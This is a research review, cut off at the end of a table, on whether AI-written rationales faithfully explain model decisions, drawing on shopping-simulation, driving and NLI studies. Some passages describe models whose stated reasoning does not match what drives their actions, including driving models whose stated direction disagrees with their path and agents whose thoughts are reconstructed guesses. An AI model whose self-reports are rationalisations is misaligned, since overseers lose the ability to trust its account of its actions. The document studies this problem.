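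Claude wrote the reasons that Lu and colleagues used, after seeing each action. Nobody asked the customers for their reasons, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well Claude's versions match human reasoning. The experiment shows that sentences of this kind help a model predict clicks. This makes it hard to accept their conclusion that the results highlight the importance of modelling why people act as well as what they do.

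### How an invented reason can improve prediction

Let *x* be the page and the session so far, *r* the reason and *a* the next action. A model that writes a reason before it acts gives each action the probability

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) p(a | r, x)

where the sum runs over all the reasons it might write. During training, the model sees reasons that Claude wrote with knowledge of the action. At test time it must write the reason before it knows the action, so the reason can contain only what the model was able to work out from *x*. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the detour through *r* would gain nothing. Any improvement must come from making the pattern easier to learn or to apply.

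The reasons could help the model in several ways. A shopping page is long, and a reason such as "I want something with high ratings" could direct the model to the relevant part. Claude's reasons could also teach a small model some facts about shopping. Writing the reason also gives the model extra steps of computation before it gives its answer. Lu and colleagues did not separate these effects, and none of them requires the reason to be true of the customer.

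Suppose a page shows two mugs, and 80 of 100 customers click on the top one because of its position. It also has better reviews. Claude sees the page and each of these 80 clicks, and writes that the customer wanted a well-reviewed mug. A model trained on these sentences learns to state that reason and choose the better-reviewed mug, which correctly predicts 80% of the clicks, but the reason is false in all 80 cases. If the shop moved the better-reviewed mug to the bottom, those 80 customers would still click on the top one, and the model's accuracy would fall to 20%.

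Lu and colleagues distinguish *accuracy-oriented* reasoning, which is good if it leads to better predictions, from *cognition-oriented* reasoning, which is good if it describes what people actually think. They aimed for accuracy. For simulated customer interviews, where a company wants to learn why people behave as they do, they recommend training on authentic recordings of people thinking aloud.

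### Asking the shoppers

*OPERA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which shares several researchers with the first project, collected reasons from the customers themselves. Participants installed a browser extension and shopped on Amazon as usual for four weeks. After certain kinds of action, they had an 8% chance of seeing a pop-up question about it, such as why they had clicked "buy now" or returned to an earlier page. The dataset contains 28,904 actions, each paired with the page on which it took place, and 604 reasons from the 51 people who contributed sessions, or about one reason for every 48 actions.

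The timing is good, since the customers had only just acted. But a question such as "Why did you use this filter?" still prompts customers to give a sensible answer, whether or not they remember their reason. Participants also had to record at least two reasons in a week to earn that week's payment, which may have encouraged quick replies. In the mug example, a customer would probably mention the reviews, as Claude did. OPeRA's reasons should be most useful for private facts that aren't on any page, such as a broken kettle or a friend's birthday.

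The researchers tested whether these reasons help existing language models predict a customer's next action. In one comparison, they removed the customer's profile, then also removed the customer's earlier reasons. Removing the reasons lowered action accuracy for GPT-4.1 (from 22.06% to 21.28%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but raised it for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3. All four changes were smaller than one percentage point, on a test of 902 actions. Each customer's history contained so few reasons that the test was very unlikely to show a large effect.

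In the follow-up *Customer-R1*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a cleaned version of OPeRA with 5,856 actions and 207 reasons. The training method needed a reason for every action, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the missing ones after seeing what the customer had done. As a result, more than 96% of the reasons came from an observer, although OPeRA is known for its first-hand reports. They also trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct actions and a valid output format, regardless of whether the reasons were true.

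The *Customer-R1* results allow a cleaner test of what reasons contribute. These are the scores with the customer's profile removed, so that only the reasons differ:

| Training | Action accuracy without reasons | With reasons | Outcome F1 without reasons | With reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.10% | 10.20% | 38.78% | 35.88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.64% | 26.27% | 44.25% | 32.46% |
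| Imitation of recorded sessions | 32.04% | 35.37% | 71.38% | 60.95% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 34.15% | 37.80% | 67.37% | 59.73% |

In every comparison, including reasons improved predictions of the next action but worsened predictions of the final outcome. Removing them was therefore harmful only on some measures, although Wang and colleagues write that it is harmful in all settings. The test used only 90 sessions, so the outcome scores are noisy, but the pattern is the opposite of the one in the larger Amazon dataset.

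*Customer-R1* also casts doubt on a result in the earlier paper, where Lu and colleagues report that reasons raised Qwen's outcome F1 on OPeRA from 71.38% to 75.85%. *Customer-R1* gives the same two figures, but the higher one belongs to a model that had both the reasons and the customer's profile. If these are the same runs, the profile accounts for more than the whole improvement in predicting purchases.

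### Reconstructed thoughts for computer-use agents

Developers of agents that operate a computer also lack recorded reasons. A recording shows where a person clicked and what they typed, but not the thoughts that the agent is supposed to produce before each step. PC Agent-E (2025) recorded 312 demonstrations and used *thought completion*, in which a language model writes the thought that might have led to each action. VideoAgentTrek (2025) extracts about 1.5 million steps from tutorial videos on the internet and adds a machine-written inner monologue.

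The guesses are probably better here than in shopping, because the person has a stated task, such as changing a setting, and each click usually has an obvious purpose. Many people who make tutorials also say what they are doing, which provides evidence missing from a silent recording. But an expert may click on a menu from habit, or after considering another route that the recording doesn't show. A reconstructed thought will tend to make the chosen route seem the natural one. This may not matter if the agent only has to finish the task, but it would matter to a supervisor who reads the agent's thoughts to find out why it did something, because the agent learned to write them from guesses about other people's reasons.

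### Prediction, rationale and explanation

Wenshuo Wang, who was not involved in the shopping studies, proposes separating three claims when deciding how much credit such results deserve. *Decision prediction* means that a model captures patterns in people's choices, and accuracy on new choices is enough to support it. *Rationale generation* means that the model produces coherent and plausible accounts of those choices, which people or experts can judge. *Decision explanation* means that there is good evidence that the account tracks what actually produced or shaped the choice.

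For the last claim, Wang asks researchers to specify what the explanation is about, such as which information people used or which rule they followed. They must then show that a weaker system could not have passed the same test. A weaker system might predict the choice and then add a persuasive story, or it might repeat familiar psychological theories. The evidence should also suit what the explanation is about, and the conclusion should cover only the people and tasks studied. Wang sets no numerical threshold and does not expect every study to rule out every rival, so researchers can still disagree about when the evidence is enough.

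The shopping results clearly show that training on real sessions made the models better at predicting what customers would do, although the best model still missed more than four out of five actions in the larger dataset. The evidence that the models can generate good reasons is weaker than the fluent examples suggest, because Lu and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the reasons. They list this as a limitation.

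None of the studies supports the claim that the generated reasons explain decisions. Lu and colleagues don't specify what cause the reasons should track. It is even harder to rule out the weaker systems, because one of them, a writer that knows the outcome and supplies a reason for it, produced the training labels. Wang regards the improvement in accuracy as the strongest evidence short of explanation, but a useful rationalization could also improve accuracy. OPeRA could provide independent evidence if researchers kept some customers' answers out of training and compared them with the model's reasons. Agreement would be informative when a customer bought something as a birthday present, but much less so when they chose a mug because it was at the top of the page.

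A shop could test that case by randomly changing the order of the mugs and recording which ones people click. The experiment would then measure the effect of position, which is the specified target. The model's reasons would have to mention position on the pages where it changes what customers do, and reviews on the pages where reviews matter more. The researchers would also need to give the same predicted clicks to a separate language model, ask it to invent reasons, and find that it does worse.

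## Tests of models trained on human-written rationales

Models trained on observers' reasons then explain their own output, and researchers have checked these explanations in several ways. Kim and colleagues scored their driving model by how closely its explanations matched the annotators' and by whether human judges thought them correct. Researchers who study language models edited the input and checked whether the answer and the explanation changed together.

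### The BDD-X driving videos

BDD-X contains 77 hours of human driving in 6,984 dashcam videos, each about 40 seconds long. Kim and colleagues asked annotators to mark when each action started and ended, and to type what the driver did and why in separate boxes. This produced 26,228 annotations, or nearly four per video. In one video, the car moves into the right lane "because it is safe to do so", then back to the left because a school bus ahead is stopping. The bus is a plausible motive, but safety is more like something an instructor would check, since it permits a lane change but seldom prompts one.

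Two annotators worked independently on 998 of the videos. Kim and colleagues compared their sentences using CIDEr, a score for how many word sequences two texts share, with extra weight on sequences that are rare in the dataset. In 165 clips, both annotators described the action in identical words, such as "the car slows down". Their explanations scored 200.72 against each other. An explanation taken from a different video with the same action description scored 136.72. So someone who knew only what the car did, and had never seen the clip, could have scored about two-thirds as high as an annotator who watched it.

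### Attention alignment

Kim and colleagues trained a system with two parts, a controller and a text generator. The controller receives the last four video frames, the car's current motion and some navigation information. A convolutional network divides the scene into a grid of 12 by 20 cells and describes each cell with 64 numbers. The controller gives each cell an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and predicts the car's acceleration and change of course from the weighted sum. It learned to match human drivers' actions.

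The text generator receives the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course, along with a weighted summary of the images, and outputs a description and an explanation for the whole clip, one word at a time. Kim and colleagues froze the controller before training the generator, so the explanations have no effect on the driving.

They compared three versions of the generator. One learns its own attention weights with no link to the controller's, and they call its output rationalization. With *strong alignment*, the generator uses the controller's weights directly. With *weak alignment*, it has its own weights but pays a penalty when they differ from the controller's:

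penalty = λ Σᵢ cᵢ (log cᵢ − log gᵢ)

cᵢ is the controller's weight on cell *i*, gᵢ is the generator's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The system adds up the penalty over all frames. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, now between two attention maps, and it is zero when the maps match. Suppose that in one frame the controller puts 0.8 of its weight on the car ahead and 0.2 on a traffic light, while the generator does the reverse. Before scaling by λ, the penalty is 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4, or about 0.83.

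Kim and colleagues call the two aligned versions introspective because their sentences draw on the parts of the scene that the controller weighted most. The rest of the generator's loss is still the negative log-probability of the annotators' words, so the annotators still determine which sentence counts as right.

| Generator | Best CIDEr-D score for explanations | Explanations judged correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
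| No alignment | 61.99 | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 66.09 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 69.52 | 66.0% |

CIDEr-D is a variant of CIDEr. For the last column, three people rated the explanations of 250 randomly chosen intervals, and an explanation counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it. Weak alignment produced 165 correct explanations, no alignment 160, and strong alignment 156. The difference between weak alignment and no alignment could easily be chance.

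Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may attend to places where something important could have been, such as a corner where a stop sign might stand, and that this interferes with the generator. If they are right, the sentences were less convincing to people because the generator drew more directly on the controller's evidence.

### Agreement with the wrong agent

The CIDEr-D scores are a weak measure even of plausibility. *Driving Behavior Explanation with Multi-level Fusion* (Ben-Younes, Zablocki and colleagues, 2020) reports a score of 59.50 for a baseline that outputs "because the light is red" for every clip. That is only about 2.5 points below the generator without alignment and 6 points above a standard video-captioning model.

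The main problem is that Kim and colleagues tested an "introspective" model by its agreement with people who had watched somebody else drive, and a better score would not solve it. If the driver slowed for a red light but the controller responds to brake lights, alignment should push the generator towards "because the car in front has stopped". That explanation describes the controller more accurately, but it scores lower because the annotator wrote about the light.

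The higher score for aligned models also doesn't show that they are more faithful. The controller learned to imitate drivers, so it probably gives a lot of weight to what drivers respond to. Its attention map would then help indicate the *driver's* reasons, and a generator that receives the map would match the annotators more often. This would raise the score even if the sentences described the controller poorly.

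Attention weights also don't reliably identify causes. A cell with a high weight contributes a lot to the sum, but changing what is in the cell may not change the output. In earlier work by Jinkyu Kim and John Canny, causal filtering removed about 60% of the strongly attended pixels. A cell that does affect the output can contain several things, such as a pedestrian in front of a parked van, so the generator may pick the right place but name the wrong object.

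Ben-Younes and colleagues connected the two parts more closely. Their explanation module receives only the driving network's internal features, not the camera images, and it raised the CIDEr-D score to 97.31. This design guarantees that the information in a sentence was present inside the driving network, but not that the network used it to drive. They had no record of why their network acted, so they assumed that a network trained to mimic a driver acts for the same reasons as the driver.

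Ben-Younes and colleagues sampled several explanations for a single clip, for which the annotator had written that the cars in front weren't moving. The samples included "because the car in front has stopped" and "because the light is red", which shows how little the labels constrain the answer. The researchers present this variety as a strength, since several explanations can hold at once. But only an experiment on the driving network could show whether it would have stopped without the light, or without the car.

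### Contradictory explanations

Text is easier to edit than video, and several groups used this to test models trained on e-SNLI, a dataset whose explanations justify labels that someone else chose. The models are small by present standards. Three of the four experiments below used T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters, and the fourth used an older design. The experiments are evidence about what this kind of training did, but they don't measure current systems.

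Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, looked for cases where a model contradicts itself. Their model writes an explanation for a pair of sentences, and a second network chooses the label from that explanation alone. They turned each explanation into statements that contradict it, for example by deleting "not" or by changing "one cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" into "eat implies sleep". For each contradictory statement, another network generated a new second sentence that might lead the model to produce that statement. They then gave the model this new sentence and checked whether its explanation contradicted the original one.

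In one pair of examples, the first sentence described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. When the second sentence was "A guy is outside in the snow", the model's explanation was that people snowboard outside, but when it was "The guy is outside", the explanation was that people do not snowboard outside.

The search found 540 distinct contradictions across 9,824 test pairs. Camburu and colleagues examined 100 of them and judged 82 of the new sentences realistic, which suggests about 443 valid contradictions, or 4.51% of the test pairs. They had also tried three times to find contradictions by hand and found none.

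A contradiction does not prove that either explanation is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a system that detects a dog in a picture when the question is about animals, but fails to detect it when the question is about huskies. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" would both describe the processing accurately. The snowboarding error may be of this kind. The second network received only the explanation, so the false statement about snowboarding was the basis for the wrong label. Why the first network generated that statement remains unexplained.

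### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can pass a test of simulatability, which is whether it helps someone predict a model's output, by simply stating the output. For a CoS-E question about what marathon runners might be prone to if they push themselves too hard, one model's explanation was that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. This reveals the answer, "exhaustion", and adds almost nothing.

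Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for explanations that leak the answer. They trained a T5 model to predict another model's answers from the question, the explanation or both. They counted an explanation as leaking if T5 could predict the answer from it alone. They measured how much adding the explanation to the question improved T5's accuracy, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and gave the two averages equal weight.

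Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 100%, while the other 10 lower it from 80% to 60%. The average gain is 16 points, but the adjusted score is (20 − 20) ÷ 2, or zero.

By this definition, the human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. Hase and colleagues don't regard leaking as a fault in itself, and a good argument often reveals its conclusion. But a model trained on such explanations can do well by learning to restate answers.

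In two of the four designs tested, a single model learned both to answer and to explain. In the other two, separate models did these jobs. Within each pair, one design wrote the explanation for a specified answer, and the other wrote it from the question alone.

| Who or what wrote the explanation | Adjusted score, e-SNLI | Adjusted score, CoS-E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 4.31 | 14.73 |
| Separate model, for a specified answer | 6.74 | 10.32 |
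| Same model, for a specified answer | 4.34 | −1.31 |
| Separate model, from the question alone | 0.55 | 3.76 |
| Same model, from the question alone | −15.83 | −7.07 |

The margins of error are as large as four or five points, so the top rows are hard to tell apart. On e-SNLI, the four designs had almost the same BLEU scores, between 19.41 and 20.94, although their adjusted scores ranged from −15.83 to 6.74. An explanation's similarity to human explanations was therefore nearly useless for judging whether it would help anyone predict the model.

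Crowd workers' ratings also had no clear relation to the adjusted score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

The adjusted score has weaknesses too. When Hase and two co-authors made the predictions themselves on 600 examples, their results for individual explanations correlated only 0.29 with the T5 model's. More importantly for faithfulness, a high score doesn't rule out rationalization, because the designs that scored better wrote explanations for answers they had been given, as an onlooker would.

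### Shared dependence of answer and explanation

An explanation can hardly be faithful if it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, devised two tests of whether explanations meet this minimum requirement. They used T5 models that output an answer followed by an explanation. Sharan Narang and colleagues, who had developed this approach, warned that such a model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

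The first test adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the answer and the explanation come from separate processes inside the model, the noise might disrupt one but not the other. On CoS-E, both were mostly stable with noise of variance 15 or less, and both broke down at about 20. In one example, the explanation at that level was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

For the second test, Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to find which input words most affected the answer. They masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of those words and retrained the model, which hurt its explanations more than masking random words did. Masking the words that mattered most for the explanation also made the answers less accurate, so both outputs depend on some of the same words.

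Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these as necessary but not sufficient conditions for faithfulness, and they are far from sufficient. An onlooker who read the same sentence and saw the answer would also write nonsense if the sentence became unreadable, and would also need the words that the answer depends on. The tests can rule out an explanation unconnected to the answer, but they cannot distinguish a report of the model's reasons from a good rationalization.

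### Influential words that go unmentioned

The most direct of these tests adds a word to the input. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, reasoned that if the new word changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word. In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the second is "A tall person in a suit". The model correctly labelled the pair neutral. When the second sentence became "A tall person in a blue suit", the model changed its label to "contradiction", which is reasonable, but its explanation was that "a man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention "blue".

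For each item, the researchers tried four words at each of four random positions. They did this once with random adjectives and adverbs, and again with words from a network trained to find insertions that change the answer. They tested the same four kinds of design as Hase and colleagues, on e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE, where the task is to pick the sentence that violates common sense. The ranges in the table cover the four designs.

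| Dataset | Items where an insertion changed the answer | Share of those with an unmentioned insertion | Share of all items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

No design was consistently the most faithful. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading the last column as the overall rate of unfaithful explanations. An item counts as a failure if any of many insertions changes the answer without appearing in the explanation, so a longer search would find more failures. They also acknowledge that an inserted word might act indirectly, by making the model rely more on another part of the sentence. They presume this is rare but did not test it.

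A second test builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. One model labelled a sentence pair "neutral" because "just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". It answered "entailment" when given "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new pair. Up to 9.7% of explanations on e-SNLI and 40.3% on ComVE failed this test.

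The theoretical argument predicts these omissions, since nobody who wrote the training explanations would have thought to cite an odd adverb. The experiment doesn't prove that the labels caused the omissions, because Atanasova and colleagues had no comparison model trained on explanations of another kind.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) reports that random insertions usually produce very unnatural sentences. The researchers kept only the most natural 5%, because many sentences in the top 20% still read badly. Some of the 2023 failures may therefore reflect how a small model handles garbled text. For *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), researchers had a language model write insertions that would make sense. *Verbosity Tradeoffs* also found that faithfulness scores rise with task accuracy, which is another reason not to apply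 the 2023 percentages to stronger models.

### Making the observer's reason true

*Explanation regularisation* tries to change a model to fit people's explanations. For example, if people highlight "disappointed" as the reason a review is negative, training can push the model to rely on that word. If this works, an observer's guess becomes an accurate account of the model.

A common version adds a term to the training loss:

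loss = task loss + attention loss

The attention loss grows as the model's attention weights shift away from the words people highlighted. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, applied it to four language models with 110 to 160 million parameters, on 14 versions of six tasks. They trained each combination of model and task version three times and compared the results with ordinary training. The last column shows the number of improvements that remained when they resampled the runs.

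| Model | Tasks with a higher average score | Consistent improvements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 |

Only 10 of the 56 combinations improved consistently. The clearest success was with BERT, whose score for recognising arguments rose by 14% on topics missing from its training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. This makes sense, because the vocabulary of one debate is little help in another, and human highlights can draw a model towards words that signal an argument on any subject. But ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo gained nothing on unfamiliar topics, and Kamp and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pedro Ferreira, Ivan Titov and Wilker Aziz in which guidance from rationales did not necessarily help on unfamiliar data.

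Kamp and colleagues hoped to use the *sufficiency* of the highlights to predict when the method would work. Sufficiency is the model's confidence in the right answer given the full text, minus its confidence given only the highlighted words. A value near zero suggests that the highlights contain everything the model needs. But low values did not reliably go with larger improvements, and the individual items that the models got right tended to have high values. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measure mainly reflects how the remaining words interact with the highlighted ones.

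An earlier study, Carton, Kanoria and Tan's *What to Learn, and How* (2021), helps explain the mixed results. On MultiRC, the reading test, a BERT model answered 68% of questions correctly from the full text and 74% from the human highlights alone. But it would have answered about a quarter of the questions it got wrong from the highlights correctly if given the full text. Dropping highlighted words did much more harm than adding irrelevant ones.

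Carton and colleagues trained models to favour including too much over leaving something out, and to ignore highlights that didn't help. Accuracy rose by 3% on MultiRC but by only 0.4% on e-SNLI. The e-SNLI highlights are flawed because the workers' instructions depended on the label, so a model can learn to infer the label from which words a worker marked. Carton and colleagues suspect this is why their adapted model scored nearly 100% from the highlights alone.

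If the aim is to make the observer's reason true, developers would need to show that the model now depends on the highlighted words. Higher accuracy doesn't show this, and the attention loss doesn't ensure it. Kamp and colleagues applied this loss to the model's last layer, where the numbers at each word's position already contain information from the rest of the text. In Jacovi and Goldberg's invented film review, the last layer could put all its attention on "disappointed" while "Iran" still influenced the numbers at that position.

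Carton and colleagues used a stricter design, in which one network selects words and another answers from those words alone. This blocks the leak through later layers but has the same weakness as the film-review example, which used the same two-part design.

### Faithfulness and plausibility together

A developer can also reward plausibility and faithfulness at once. In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) trained a network that selects important words together with the model that performs the task. Their loss has four parts. One rewards correct answers, and another rewards agreement with human highlights, which they treat as plausibility. The other two concern faithfulness, and reward the networks when the selected words are enough for a confident answer and when removing those words lowers the model's confidence.

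Unlike human labels, the faithfulness terms depend on the model's own behaviour. If the selector picks "disappointed" and the model's confidence stays the same without that word, the loss goes up, whatever the annotators thought. Training can lower the loss by selecting a different word or by making the model depend more on this one. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini report improvements in accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility, and a composite score 11% above earlier methods on e-SNLI and 3% on CoS-E. Faithfulness and plausibility can therefore improve together in a small classifier. The evidence would be stronger if training had not used the measures of faithfulness.

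Sun more recently compared highlights of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. The phrase pairs did best on most measures, but they showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotations and comprehensiveness, which is how much a model's confidence drops when the highlighted text is removed. One would expect this trade-off if models rely partly on words that people consider unimportant.

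Two methods in the same thesis use measurements of the model to decide what an explanation should be about. G-TEx (2025) finds the input words that influence the model's answer, then feeds them into the part of the network that writes the explanation. It did better than earlier methods on the test of unmentioned insertions. CLUE (2026) applies a similar idea to fact-checking by identifying pairs of phrases that agree or conflict and steering a language model to cite them when explaining its uncertainty. People generally rated the explanations from both methods as less redundant and better overall, so the gain in faithfulness did not make them less readable.

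The size of that gain depends on how faithfulness is measured. In another study, Sun and colleagues trained models to do well on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness, then scored them on others. Some of these measures change the text of the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, while others remove the relevant knowledge from the model's weights. Improvements on one measure did not consistently carry over to the rest. A developer who finds that faithfulness and plausibility have risen together should therefore repeat the comparison with a measure of faithfulness that was not used in training.

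## Intervention tests on driving models that state reasons

Some driving models now write a sentence stating their next manoeuvre and the reason for it before they generate the car's path. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) presents this as a safety feature of its Alpamayo models, because it makes their decisions "inspectable and auditable". An auditor can rely on the sentence only if it is connected to the path. Researchers have begun to test that connection by changing the sentence or the scene and measuring how the path changes.

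### How annotators write Chain of Causation labels

Alpamayo learned to explain its driving from NVIDIA's Chain of Causation dataset. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) lists several faults in earlier driving labels. Some labels, such as advice to be cautious, were too vague to identify a manoeuvre. Some cited background conditions such as sunny weather. Others cited events that came after the manoeuvre, because the annotators had watched the whole clip, as annotators also did for BDD-X.

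The new procedure starts with a keyframe, usually half a second before the car begins to change its behaviour. An annotator watches only the two seconds before the keyframe and lists whatever might influence the driver, such as a cyclist or a narrowing lane. The annotator then watches the next six seconds and picks the driver's first decision from a closed list. The list has seven options for speed, such as yielding, and eight for steering, such as changing lane or "nudging", a small sideways move to leave room for an obstacle. Finally, the annotator writes a sentence linking the decision to causes noted in the first step. A second annotator checks every label, and auditors recheck 10% to 20% of them.

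People verify only about a tenth of the data, and a model such as GPT-5 writes the other labels by a similar procedure. GPT-5 also graded a sample and scored these labels 132.8% higher on causal relationships than free-form explanations. Its grades agreed with human grades 92% of the time, but the human graders were also observers.

The closed list largely removes the vagueness, and the two-second limit keeps annotators from citing a pedestrian who stepped out after the car had begun to brake. Some hindsight remains, because annotators choose among the possible causes after seeing what the driver did. For example, if there is a cyclist on the right and a parked van on the left, the annotator notes both, watches the car move left, and then writes that it moved left because of the cyclist.

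The driver's reason is still a guess. Under one rule, annotators must prefer the immediate cause, so they should attribute a stop behind another car at a red light to the car, not the light. In the earlier worked example, where the car ahead was the true cause in 70% of scenes, this rule would make every label "car". The labels would be right 70% of the time instead of 38%, but they would not show which drivers had responded to the light.

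Annotators also discard clips of illegal or unsafe driving, which probably removes many manoeuvres made for embarrassing reasons. If nothing visible explains a decision, they can mark the cause as unobserved. This is a sensible safeguard, but they can still choose a visible cause that looks right but is wrong.

*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to roadworks, with language models as the annotators. The researchers withhold later frames when the model names causes, to keep it from working backwards from the outcome. But the model also receives a list of objects sorted by whether they lie on the driver's path, which the researchers took from the driver's future route. A traffic cone therefore gets extra attention partly because of where the driver later went.

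Estimates of how often models get causes wrong vary widely. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 explained recorded manoeuvres, and human experts sent back two of the roughly 5,000 explanations they reviewed. In *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 marked which objects in a scene were affecting the car, and reviewers corrected 46% of 3,189 scenes, most often by reclassifying a supposed cause as irrelevant. The studies differed both in the models' tasks and in what the reviewers checked. A reviewer who asks whether an explanation is logical will pass many that would fail a check of each claimed cause.

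### Rewards for reasoning and consistency

A model trained on these labels may still describe one manoeuvre and carry out another. *Alpamayo-R1* therefore adds reinforcement learning. The model generates several outputs for each scene, and training raises the probability of those with above-average rewards. Part of the reward is for a smooth, collision-free path close to the human driver's, and the rest depends on the sentence the model writes.

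Another model, such as DeepSeek-R1, judges the quality of the reasoning by comparing the sentence with the Chain of Causation label and scoring it from 0 to 5. This rewards agreement with an observer, as the scores for the BDD-X model did. If the network brakes for the car ahead but the label gives a red light as the reason, the accurate explanation might get only a 3, the score for roughly correct behaviour with incomplete or slightly incorrect reasoning.

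To judge consistency, a program converts the path into simple actions, such as "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the sentence. The reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. The program never checks the stated cause, so a car that slows gets the same reward whether its sentence cites the light, the car ahead or a pedestrian. The sentence also doesn't have to guide the path, because a network could get the reward by working out a path from the camera images and writing a sentence to match.

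According to *Alpamayo-R1*, reinforcement learning raised reasoning quality by 45% and consistency by 37%. The weights NVIDIA released, since renamed Alpamayo 1, lack those gains because they come from before that training. In *Reasoning-Trajectory Misalignment*, a user called dedarrow reported that the released model would output a plan to nudge left past a parked car and then curve right, causing collisions in a simulator. The user suspected that the missing reinforcement learning was the cause.

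Alpamayo-1.5, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, did undergo reinforcement learning, according to its model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026). The card repeats the 45% and 37% figures, but beside them is a leftover reminder to update the number for the 10-billion-parameter model, so the figures evidently come from an earlier model.

### Edits to the model's reasoning

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested the public Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5 and two other models, AutoVLA and ORION. They used 799 scenes from a dataset called DriveLM and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. In each scene, they let the model write its reasoning, changed the text, and had the model generate a path from the changed version. They made five kinds of change:

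- deleting the text
- replacing it with filler (full stops and line breaks) of the same length
- swapping in the decision from another scene
- negating the decision with a fixed template
- having a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right"

Rewording a text might disturb the path slightly even if the meaning stays the same, so Manalu and colleagues also tried a paraphrase of each text and subtracted its effect. For example, if a paraphrase moves the path by 0.2 metres on average and a rewritten decision moves it by 0.8, the effect of the new meaning is 0.6 metres.

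For comparison, they blanked the camera images, which moved the models' paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the blanking effect for the same model and dataset.

| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Negated | Rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 1% | 10% |
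| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% | −1% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 18% | 19% |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly to only one of the three changes in meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three, and these responses were 14% to 19% as large as its response to blanking the text.

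Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's stated reasoning changed its planned path no more than paraphrasing it did, so the model can plan almost the same path without the reasoning. A contradictory sentence does change the path. The most likely interpretation is that the stated reasoning usually repeats information the planner already gets from the cameras, and affects the path mainly when the two conflict.

Manalu and colleagues call the connection weak, and the distances support this. The most effective edit moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 0.64 metres on average and its endpoint by 2.1 metres. The model plans 6.4 seconds ahead. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in that time, or 32 if it brakes steadily to a halt over that time, so fully following an edit from "stop" to "keep going" would move the endpoint by about 32 metres. Edits to a nudge should move it much less, so the average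 doesn't show how often the model followed the edits. The average also measures only the size of the movement, and the path may not have moved in the direction the new text described.

Weak dependence on the text is a problem for the claim that the text explains the car's path. It isn't necessarily a fault in the car, which shouldn't drive through a red light just because a sentence described the road as clear.

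All three edits that changed the explanation's meaning changed the stated decision. None kept the decision and replaced only the reason, for example by changing "slow down for the pedestrian" to "slow down for the red light". The results therefore show how much the stated manoeuvre affects the path, but not whether the stated reason has any effect of its own.

### Stated direction and actual path

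Manalu and colleagues also checked the models' unedited output. In scenes where a model stated that it would move left or right, they recorded which side its path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
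| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

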